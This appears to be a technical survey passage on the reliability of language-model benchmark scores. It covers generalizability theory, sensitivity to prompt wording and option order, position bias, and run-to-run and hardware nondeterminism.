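A crossed design is best for a G study but often wasteful afterwards. If the evaluator pairs each of 16 wordings with a different order and runs each pair once, every error component is divided by 16, and Eρ² reaches 0.96 with half as many calls as the 4 × 4 × 2 design. Brennan finds a smaller gain of this kind, from .74 to .76, when a different set of raters marks each essay topic.

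### Alpha, the intraclass correlation and Spearman-Brown

The older reliability coefficients are special cases of generalizability theory in which only one facet varies. For example, the evaluator might ask 200 questions in four wordings, with one option order and one run each. Because the order never changes, the question × order variance cannot be separated from real differences between questions, and the apparent question component is 0.120 + 0.020 = 0.140. Because each prompt has only one run, the question × wording and run components merge into a residual of 0.025 + 0.030 = 0.055.

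The intraclass correlation is the share of variance due to the object of measurement. For a single wording it is 0.140/(0.140 + 0.055), or 0.72. This form ignores general differences between wordings and corresponds to Eρ². The form that corresponds to Φ adds the wording component to the denominator and comes to 0.71.

The Spearman-Brown formula projects the reliability of an average of K measurements from the reliability ρ of one:

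ρ(K) = Kρ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If a single measurement has reliability ρ = 0.72, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.91 for the average of K = 4 measurements. This calculation is a decision (D) study with a single facet, and dividing the residual variance by 4 in the formula for Eρ² gives the same result.

Cronbach's alpha reaches that figure by another route. It compares the variance of each measurement with the variance of their sum:

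α = K/(K − 1) × [1 − (sum of the K separate variances)/(variance of the sum)]

Each wording's scores have a variance of 0.195 across questions, so the four variances sum to 0.78. The variance of the summed scores is 16 × 0.140 + 4 × 0.055, or 2.46. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 0.78/2.46), which is again 0.91.

The correct coefficient for this design is only 0.78 over a universe that includes other option orders, because 0.020 of the apparent question variance is error. Lee and Harris likewise note that alpha computed from one sitting of a school test leaves out the variation between occasions, so it tends to overstate how reliable scores are across days.

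The Spearman-Brown formula overestimates reliability when error comes from several facets and an evaluator increases the number of samples for only one of them. If a single call has a reliability of 0.615, the formula predicts 0.98 for 32 calls. That would be right if every call used a randomly drawn wording and order, but running one prompt 32 times gives 0.72. The formula divides all the error by 32, although repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce the error from its wording and order.

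### Estimating the components

Nobody observes variance components directly. The traditional way to estimate them is the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which works from mean squares, measures of how widely a set of averages is spread. Even if all questions were equally hard for the model, their average scores would differ somewhat by chance, and the calculation has to subtract that chance spread. In the study of 200 questions and four wordings, the expected mean squares are

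MS(question) = σ²(residual) + 4σ²(q)

MS(wording) = σ²(residual) + 200σ²(w)

MS(residual) = σ²(residual)

If the observed values are 0.615, 0.455 and 0.055, then the question component is (0.615 − 0.055)/4 = 0.140 and the wording component is (0.455 − 0.055)/200 = 0.002. Designs with more facets need more subtractions of the same kind.

The subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. This happens when the true component is close to zero and the mean square for wording falls by chance below the residual. Cronbach and colleagues suggested replacing a negative estimate with zero, which is simple but biases the results upwards. Bayesian methods avoid the problem by restricting estimates to values of zero or more. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses a Bayesian method and computes the coefficients from the whole range of plausible components, which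 gives each coefficient an interval.

ANOVA also becomes awkward when data are missing, as they often are when a model's reply contains no readable answer. Most recent work therefore uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variance components that make the observed scores most probable, but it underestimates variances because it treats estimated averages as if they were known exactly. REML corrects for this by using only the information that doesn't depend on those averages, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary sample variance. Kishore found that REML and ANOVA agreed to three decimal places on complete, balanced data, and that deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than .001.

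#### Few conditions per facet

The example estimates how much wordings differ from only four averages, one per wording. The wording variance component of 0.002 has a standard error of about 0.0019 by the usual formula, which assumes normally distributed scores. Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the theory's weak point, and they review simulations in which a facet needed at least eight conditions for stable estimates.

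A study with few prompt wordings can estimate some variance components much more precisely than others. Kishore's 95% interval for the prompt component, estimated from four prompts, runs from 0.016 to 0.996 around an estimate of 0.053. The interval for the interaction between prompts and the responses being rated is only 0.041 to 0.068, because every response contributes information about it. Eρ² depends on the interactions, while Φ also depends on the main effects, so a study with few wordings can estimate Eρ² fairly well but Φ only poorly. Even the narrow interval depends on the assumption that untested wordings would reorder the responses about as much as the tested ones did. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

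#### Right-or-wrong scores

The linear model treats a score as a sum of effects, which suits ratings better than scores of 0 or 1. If the model answers a question correctly with probability P, the variance between runs is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for a question it gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99% of the time. A single run component of 0.030 is therefore an average over questions whose variance between runs differs widely.

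The alternative is to add up the effects on the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P):

log[P/(1 − P)] = μ + q + w + o + qw + qo + wo + qwo

Statisticians call this a generalized linear mixed model. The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. A wording that adds 1 to the logit of every question raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%. On the logit scale, this is purely a wording effect. On the linear scale, the wording appears to help some questions much more than others, so part of its effect counts as question × wording interaction. When Messing re-estimated the MMLU components on the logit scale, the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, though questions remained by far the largest source.

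NIST's summary gives an example where such a statistical model is informative. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and the other about logical validity. The language models were more consistent on each table question, and the table questions also differed more from one another. When questions are the object of measurement, both facts make the scores on the table problems more reliable.

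Reliability coefficients on the logit and probability scales are not interchangeable. The Stanford chapter describes its logit-scale coefficient as an ideal, the reliability an evaluator would get by observing the log-odds directly. In practice, evaluators observe right and wrong answers, which add variance of P(1 − P). To project the reliability of an average of these scores, they need variance components on the probability scale, either estimated on that scale or converted from the logit model.

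#### Paraphrases that nobody drew at random

The theory treats wordings as a random sample from a universe, but evaluators write the wordings themselves or have a language model do it, and no list of all acceptable wordings exists to draw from. In 1965, the psychologist Jane Loevinger raised this objection to psychometrics in general, arguing that experts select test items and that sampling is not random without some way of indexing the population. Shavelson and Webb reply with exchangeability, an idea from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A facet may count as random if swapping the conditions in the study for others outside it would not change what anyone would expect of the results.

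The reply is sound within limits, but it replaces a question about sampling with a judgment about which prompts are exchangeable, and that judgment can determine the result. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. Under this rule, Messing excluded one of five MMLU prompts because it omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses to it were cut off. Including that prompt and scoring the truncated responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

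*Knowledge without Wisdom* defines the universe more broadly. It treats a plain prompt, a step-by-step reasoning prompt and a pseudo-retrieval prompt as three samples from a universe of common strategies, whereas Messing would normally treat a switch to step-by-step reasoning as a separate factor in the design. The broader universe suits a claim about how a model performs however people choose to prompt it. The narrower universe is better for answer stability, which concerns conditions that should not matter, because extra reasoning can legitimately improve an answer. But if the universe is so narrow that it contains only near-identical paraphrases, a model will look steadier than its users would find it. A set of paraphrases written by one language model may have this fault even if every paraphrase is accurate.

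#### Interactions hidden in the residual

In the study with one run per prompt, the residual of 0.055 combined run-to-run noise with the question × wording interaction. As the Stanford chapter points out, no statistical method can separate the two when each cell has only one response. An evaluator who treated the whole residual as run noise and accepted the apparent question component of 0.140 as correct would project an Eρ² of 0.99 for 32 runs of one prompt, when the correct figure is 0.72.

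Running each prompt at least twice in the G study separates the run component from the interaction. Repeated runs do not reveal the effect of a facet that the study held constant, so question × order variance is still counted as real differences between questions unless the evaluator also varies the order. At temperature 0 the run component is usually close to zero, so one run per prompt may be enough to estimate the interactions. Those estimates apply only to greedy decoding and may differ considerably from the components at the temperature people use.

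## Changes in prompt wording and option order

Rewording or reordering a prompt shifts the answer probabilities, but whether the answer changes depends largely on how close the leading options were. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports this pattern for 41 versions of open models when the options were reordered. The gap between the two most probable options in the original order predicted whether an answer would change with the order, with a median AUROC of 0.85. The gap remained informative among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the result does not only reflect models being steadier on questions they can answer.

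### Paraphrase, format, instruction position and examples

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" often group several kinds of change. A paraphrase expresses the same question or instruction in other words. A format change alters the layout or the required form of the reply, for instance by numbering the options instead of lettering them. Other changes move an instruction closer to or further from the text it applies to, or vary the number, content or order of solved examples in the prompt.

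Adding examples to a prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning can legitimately improve an answer, whereas reordering the same examples adds no information. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) uses this distinction in its design. One test changes only the order of a fixed set of examples, and another changes only their position relative to the text that the model has to classify.

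The best-known figure for format dates from 2024, when Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that superficial formatting choices could move the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by as much as 76 percentage points. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, provide a more recent comparison for small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used five prompt variants. For multiple-choice questions these were:

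| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | An instruction to answer, the question, then a request for only the letter |
| Moved instruction | An instruction with the list of letters, the question, then "Correct answer letter:" |
| Examples | Three solved questions, then the new one |
| Reasoning | A request to think step by step and put the letter on the last line |
| Implicit | The question followed by "The answer is:" |

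Each model was tested on the same 500 examples per benchmark for every variant, with greedy decoding. Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy for all five main models on two tasks in which the model labels a single short text: SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news item. The losses ranged from 0.061 for Phi-4-mini on SST-2 to 0.471 for Llama 3.2 3B on AG News, where accuracy fell from 0.747 to 0.276, close to guessing among four topics.

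On the two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved accuracy by no more than 0.063 in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a short text separated from its instruction could be something to classify or to continue, whereas a longer question makes the task clear. They did not test this. Another possible reason is that the multiple-choice baseline template also begins with an instruction, so the two versions differ less than the variant's name suggests.

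Larger models were not consistently more stable. For ten models, Karmakar and Chatterjee correlated model size with the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the four variants other than the reasoning prompt. The rank correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and none was statistically significant. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there were large exceptions. On SST-2, Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a gap of 0.084, while Mistral 7B had a gap of 0.500.

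One result in the same comparison may be misleading. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 0.916 on SST-2, so its accuracy on one prompt must have been below 0.09, on a task where guessing gives about 0.5. To do so badly, a model must either reverse the labels or write replies that the scoring software cannot read. Unreadable replies seem more likely here, because the model was trained to reason at length but had only 32 tokens to answer.

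### The scoring objection

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, uses no written reply and takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Another searches the reply for an exact pattern. Either can miss a correct answer when a new prompt leads the model to express it differently.

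To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and had another language model judge whether each response matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 with conventional scoring to 0.005 with the judge. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

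The improvement was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50. A higher figure of 0.90 includes three proprietary models, but adding models of clearly different ability can raise a rank correlation under any scoring method. On mathematics problems, where the software could recognize equivalent expressions, rigid rules worked almost as well as the judge, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965.

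*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) still uses log-likelihood scoring but gives each option the score of its most probable paraphrase. This raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts, so it did not favour wrong ones.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a flaw in their own scoring software made accuracy appear to fall when they asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge. The measured average for the five main models dropped from 0.796 to 0.142, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. The scorer accepted an answer only if the response, or its last non-empty line, began with the correct letter, but most responses began with a word such as "Let" and gave the letter in the middle of a sentence.

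They tried two repairs on the stored responses. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised average accuracy to 0.755. Adding "Final answer:" to each response and making the model produce one of the four letters raised it to 0.808. The text search is the stricter test of the objection because it changes only the scoring, while the second repair requires new output from the model. The search still recovered 94% of the apparent loss. It did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B, where some responses repeated a letter over and over and caused search errors.

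The objection therefore explains nearly all of that collapse. Karmakar and Chatterjee report rescored accuracy only for ARC-Challenge, so the objection may also explain part of the accuracy lost on SST-2 and AG News when the instruction was moved. On SST-2 with the instruction moved, Mistral 7B scored 0.434 and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.488. Both scores are below chance, which would be surprising if every reply contained a readable label.

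However, Hua and colleagues themselves found that some answers remain unstable after careful scoring. Human raters judged the responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong, and the other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once. GPQA Diamond had the lowest consistency, at 52%. Fewer questions would have changed with fewer templates, but rigid scoring cannot have caused these changes.

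Gemma 2's average accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed across templates, yet its answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong. Average accuracy can therefore hide the question × wording interaction. Hua and colleagues make a good case that benchmark averages are steadier than earlier work suggested. But a confidence figure usually concerns one answer, and their human ratings are less reassuring about the stability of individual answers.

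### Preference for a position or a label

In the usual layout, the first option is also option A. A model that chooses it too often may be biased toward the first position, the label "A", or both. To separate these biases, an evaluator has to change the labels while leaving the contents in place, or print the letters out of order. Moving only the options' contents is not enough, because the letter A stays at the top.

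Researchers disagree about which preference matters more. In 2024, Chujie Zheng and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to the label tokens. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, takes the same view and cites an experiment that moved the labels across positions. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), Ovcharov reached a different conclusion using questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. He showed models the four options without the question, which left them little to go on but their habits.

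Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time when the labels were Latin letters, 9.8% when they were Cyrillic letters and 9.0% when they were digits. Its avoidance of the first option therefore seems to depend on position, although a general aversion to first labels would produce much the same result, since "1" begins a familiar series just as "A" does. Printing the labels out of order would better separate the two explanations. The labels did affect how often it chose the last option, which was 41.5% of the time with Latin letters, 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits.

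These habits differ greatly between models. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B chose A 92% of the time and Ministral 8B only 2%. Llama's accuracy of 29.2% looked better than chance almost entirely because 29% of the correct answers happened to be at A.

### A stable answer that moves with the options

Ok and colleagues give a real example of a preference for A. They asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, and rotated the four options:

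| Options, from A to D | Reply | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | heat |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | A | electrical |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | A | solar |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | A | light |

An evaluator who used only the first order could repeat the question a hundred times under greedy decoding and get the correct answer, "heat", every time, so the answer would look perfectly stable. Across the four orders, agreement and accuracy are both only 25%, the same as for a guesser that always chose A.

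The probabilities show that Phi-3-mini had some information about the right answer, but its preference for position A was strong enough to override that information. In the last three orders, heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A had nearly all the rest. Averaging each option's probability over the four orders would therefore put heat first.

### Permutation designs

A full permutation design asks each question with its options in every possible order. K options have K! orders, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. A cyclic design uses only the K rotations, as in the radiator example, so each option appears in each position once.

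The cyclic design puts each option in every position equally often, but it does not balance which options appear next to each other. In the radiator question, light comes immediately after heat in three of the four rotations. Using only four orders also gives fewer chances to observe a change. When Ok and colleagues ran eight of their models in all 24 orders, 47.2% of questions received more than one answer, compared with 37.7% in the four rotations. The two designs ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost identically, so a cyclic design is good for comparing models but underestimates how many answers depend on order.

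Designs that use only two orders require fewer model calls. Reversing the list takes one extra call, but it tests each option in at most two positions, and the middle option never moves if the number of options is odd. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes a test that compares accuracy on original law-school admission questions with accuracy on a copy with shuffled options. With five options, a random shuffle has a one-in-five chance of leaving any given option in its original position. Comparing total accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out, so the evaluator should count changed answers as well.

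A different design moves the correct answer into each position in turn. If a model ignored the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer at A would equal the rate at which it chose A, and likewise for the other letters. Those rates sum to 1, so the four accuracies would too. Ovcharov ran this test with the questions hidden. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy ranged from 0.122 with the correct answer at A to 0.650 with it at D, but the four accuracies summed to 1.427, so the model had a strong position habit and also used some information from the options. GPT-5.6 had little position habit, and its accuracies summed to 2.009.

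#### Why an even spread of letters is not enough

Some studies check only whether a model chooses each position equally often. Ok and colleagues prove that, in a balanced design,

unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

where the unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen content changes with the order, and the positional skew is the same standard deviation among those questions only. The reason is simple. An answer that stays with the same content lands once on every letter over the rotations, so only the answers that change can make the letters uneven. If some of those lean towards A and others towards D, the totals may still look even.

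*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) presented Claude with five options in a new random order on every run. In one group of scenarios, Claude chose the first position 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Over 29,580 answers this small lean is statistically unmistakable, but the totals do not show how many answers changed with the order.

The same distinction applies to remedies. One method estimates a model's general preference for each letter and divides it out of the probabilities. Ok and colleagues found that this made the letter choices more even but left the flip rate almost unchanged. Another method multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, then chooses the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips, but about two in five of the questions it stabilized ended up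 with a wrong answer. Both methods need the option probabilities. As *GYROval* points out, companies that host models rarely provide these, so evaluators of hosted models usually have to vary the order and collect the answers.

Order effects can also change which model appears better. Norah Alzahrani and colleagues reported in 2024 that reordering options alone could alter leaderboard rankings. In the newer tests by Ok and colleagues, 15.4% of model pairs switched rank on a benchmark at least once across the rotations. Combining each order with its reverse lowered this to 10.6%.

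### Reversed questionnaires

Questionnaires need a slightly different analysis because their options form a scale. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the order of the options. Each number stayed with its text, so "5: strongly agree" moved from the bottom of the list to the top. This design detects a preference for a position but not for a number, since a model that always replied "5" would appear perfectly consistent.

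For comparison, the study also replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark. The figures below are the average percentages of answers that stayed the same:

| Model | Sexism, reversed | Sexism, punctuation | Racism, reversed | Racism, punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 54 | 93 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 87 | 28 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 | 98 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86 | 86 | 70 | 64 |

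Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism scale when the option order changed, but none when the punctuation changed. An evaluator who tested only punctuation would therefore have called it perfectly reliable. A model that always chose the same end of the list would produce the same results.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 30% of its racism-scale answers when the options were reversed, but it changed even more of them when only the punctuation differed. Because the models ran at their default temperatures, much of this may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of option order.

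### Newer and larger models

Wording now seems to have little effect on the average accuracy of strong models. Ovcharov gave three models 400 of the judicial questions in five phrasings, this time with the question visible. Accuracy differed between the best and worst phrasing by 0.005 for GPT-5.6, 0.020 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.037 for the weaker Nova Pro. Changing the option labels moved accuracy by at most 0.027. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found similar stability in choices without an answer key. Four models had to choose what to attend to first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and 262 paraphrased prompts produced no statistically reliable shift in their overall choices.

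In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse remembered information, paraphrasing 50 samples changed one failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Eight points is only four samples, so the difference between the two models' changes may be due to chance.

Individual answers can still change often. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of the instructions changed 11.3%, 13.0% and 15.7% of the labels. Some of the changes may be run-to-run variation, and many tasks probably lay near the boundary between the labels. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested nine models that interpret medical images and found that, on the same benchmark, paraphrases changed the least stable model's answers 11 times as often as the most stable model's. A general claim that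 modern models are insensitive to wording would therefore be too strong.

For option order, the most useful recent measurements compare reordering with simple repetition. Ok and colleagues put questions from five MMLU subjects to three OpenAI models and asked for a single letter. They counted how often two calls gave different answers:

| Model | Same order twice | Two different orders |
|---|---|---|
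| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly changed more answers than repeating the question did, and the difference was about four percentage points. Option order had no detectable effect on GPT-6.1 Sol's answers to these questions.

A system can answer consistently when a prompt is repeated exactly but change some answers when the options are reordered. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a system that chose between pairs of statements made the same choice on 98.6% of 493 exact repetitions, but swapping the two statements changed about 9% of its choices. Testing only exact repetitions would have made the system look much more stable than it was.

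Some of the apparent progress comes from higher accuracy. If a model's answer to a question changes over K balanced orders, at least one of the K answers must be wrong, so the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − accuracy). A model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions, tested in four orders, can therefore have a flip rate of at most 20%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes Tamba's 2026 tests of four commercial models, whose results are consistent with this. Tamba used every option order and could detect position bias only where accuracy was roughly between 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors for a bias to show.

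Accuracy is only part of the explanation, because some newer models also have weaker preferences for particular answer positions. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 chose the four positions 24%, 27%, 27% and 22% of the time. Reasoning before answering does not guarantee such an even spread. DeepSeek R1, which also reasons at length, chose A 12% of the time and D 35%. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was steady across phrasings when it could see the question, but without the question its accuracy depended heavily on the position of the correct answer. Stability on a benchmark that a model has nearly mastered is therefore weak evidence of stability on questions it finds difficult.

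## Repeated sampling and numerical variation

GPT-6 Luna changed about one answer in six when Ok and colleagues repeated the question. The obvious cause is the random draw that picks each token. Some variation persists at temperature 0, where there is no draw, because rounding in the model's calculations can differ between runs. A tester may also mistake a change in the model for this ordinary variation.

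### The variance of a single run

A right-or-wrong score has a variance between runs of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gets the question right with this exact prompt. For p = 0.7, the variance is 0.21. The average of R independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/R, so averaging ten runs reduces it to 0.021. That is still a standard deviation of 0.14, and ten runs would give between five and nine right answers about 92% of the time.

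Reruns also show how large this variance is across a benchmark. Two runs differ in correctness on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of questions on which they differ estimates the average of p(1 − p). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends this question-by-question method. The common alternative, comparing the total scores of a few runs, is much less precise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, its estimate had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

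*Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,162 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect with three random seeds, and that its answers to 111 of them (9.6%) varied between seeds. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), so the average variance between runs was about 0.032. At an accuracy of 94.5%, which the model reached on one seed, the total variance of the scores is 0.945 × 0.055, or 0.052. Random sampling therefore produced roughly three fifths of the variance, even though the model answered nine in ten questions consistently. All the unstable answers came from problems with five or more variables.

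### Long reasoning traces

Many models write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Suppose each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of differing between two runs. A five-token reply would differ 0.05% of the time, but a trace of 10,000 tokens would differ 63% of the time. Two different traces can still reach the same answer, but if one run starts with the wrong method, every later step builds on that choice.

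*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the reasoning. Models also tend to reason longer on harder questions, so this does not show that longer reasoning causes instability. Giving the strongest models a larger reasoning budget reduced the share due to variance. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning effort of three models, with ten runs at each setting, and found no reliable change in the quality or variability of the answers.

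In their main experiment, Potatmitis and colleagues ran 12 models and 10 prompting strategies 30 times each on six tasks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, o4-mini outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of comparisons between runs. A tester who ran each model once would have failed to rank the better model higher about one time in eight.

They also report that "repeat effects" account for only 0.6% of the variance in the comparison of models, but that figure covers only shifts that raise or lower the score of a whole run. If a model gets one question right that it previously missed and misses another that it previously got right, the change counts as unexplained variance, which was 26.7%.

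### Why temperature zero is not enough

Numerical variation at temperature 0 arises in four steps.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) illustrate the effect in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again.

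A model's raw scores depend on sums of thousands of terms, which a graphics processor (GPU) splits into parts and adds in parallel. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split the sums depends on the batch's size. The order of addition can therefore vary with how busy the server is, and so can one user's result.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to how the GPU schedules parallel computations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this common explanation. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results, but computing a row alone gave a different result from computing it as part of a larger batch. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues also fit this account, because the team varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs, each of which can alter the order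 in a repeatable way. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the server's scheduling and memory management also matter, for instance when it processes a long prompt in several pieces.

Third, the rounding difference has to change which token scores highest, which happens only when the leading tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose a different word.

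Once a token changes, it becomes part of the input for everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the responses matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In total there were 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times.

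### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They compared BF16 with FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds much less. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the settings, in percentage points, on 30 competition problems (AIME 2024) and 500 other mathematics problems (MATH500). The first two models write reasoning traces.

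| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The largest figure, described in the paper's summary as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", is the standard deviation of 12 results, not the gap between the best and worst, as the wording suggests. That gap must have been at least 17 points. Much of the variation is due to the small number of problems. Marking each of 30 problems right or wrong by coin toss would also give a standard deviation of about nine points, and the same model's standard deviation on 500 problems was only 1.04 points.

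Numerical differences are harder to isolate above temperature 0, where sampling also varies the answers. At a temperature of 0.7, with 16 runs on each of 30 AIME problems, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of up to 1.7 points across hardware settings, which Yuan and colleagues attribute largely to rounding. But if p is the probability of answering a problem correctly, and p(1 − p) averaged 0.1 across the problems, sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.1/480), or 1.4 points. Rounding may change which answers a model samples without making them much more varied.

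The text of a response changes far more often than its answer. On MATH500, over 90% of the first model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on a server, using 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0. Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems, but its final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the answer on 16. The changed answers had little net effect on Qwen's accuracy, which stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%.

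Other measurements of variation at temperature 0 range from negligible to large. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) found standard deviations below half a point when it ran a vision-language model with three random seeds. But a seed has no effect on greedy decoding, so this result is little evidence about the effects of changes in load or hardware. Potatmitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. They were testing prompting strategies, some of which call the model many times and add randomness of their own, so rounding was only one possible cause.

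### Fixes and their costs

The simplest remedy is to compute in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues say this doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's parameters in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged with it.

Batch-invariant software adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. With it, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's responses about Feynman were identical, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request needing such software can cut a server's total output by 56%. Its own method generates tokens without fixing the order of additions, which is faster, then checks them using a fixed order and discards any that differ.

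Xin and colleagues describe a system that keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from affecting which ones the server uses. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. Only the server's operator can install the system, and its guarantee covers only one combination of model, software and hardware.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic output on principle and treats variation as valuable in language models. The narrower concern for measuring answer stability is that a deterministic server hides near ties, much as greedy decoding hides the spread of answers.

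### Silent model updates

A provider can change a model, its hidden instructions or its servers without changing the name that customers use. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this happens by sending requests to 189 model services every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x", and the researchers recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. For an unchanged model, these probabilities fluctuate around a steady average, so a lasting shift in the average suggests an update. Six of the ten providers had between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. The test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, but either could change the answers.

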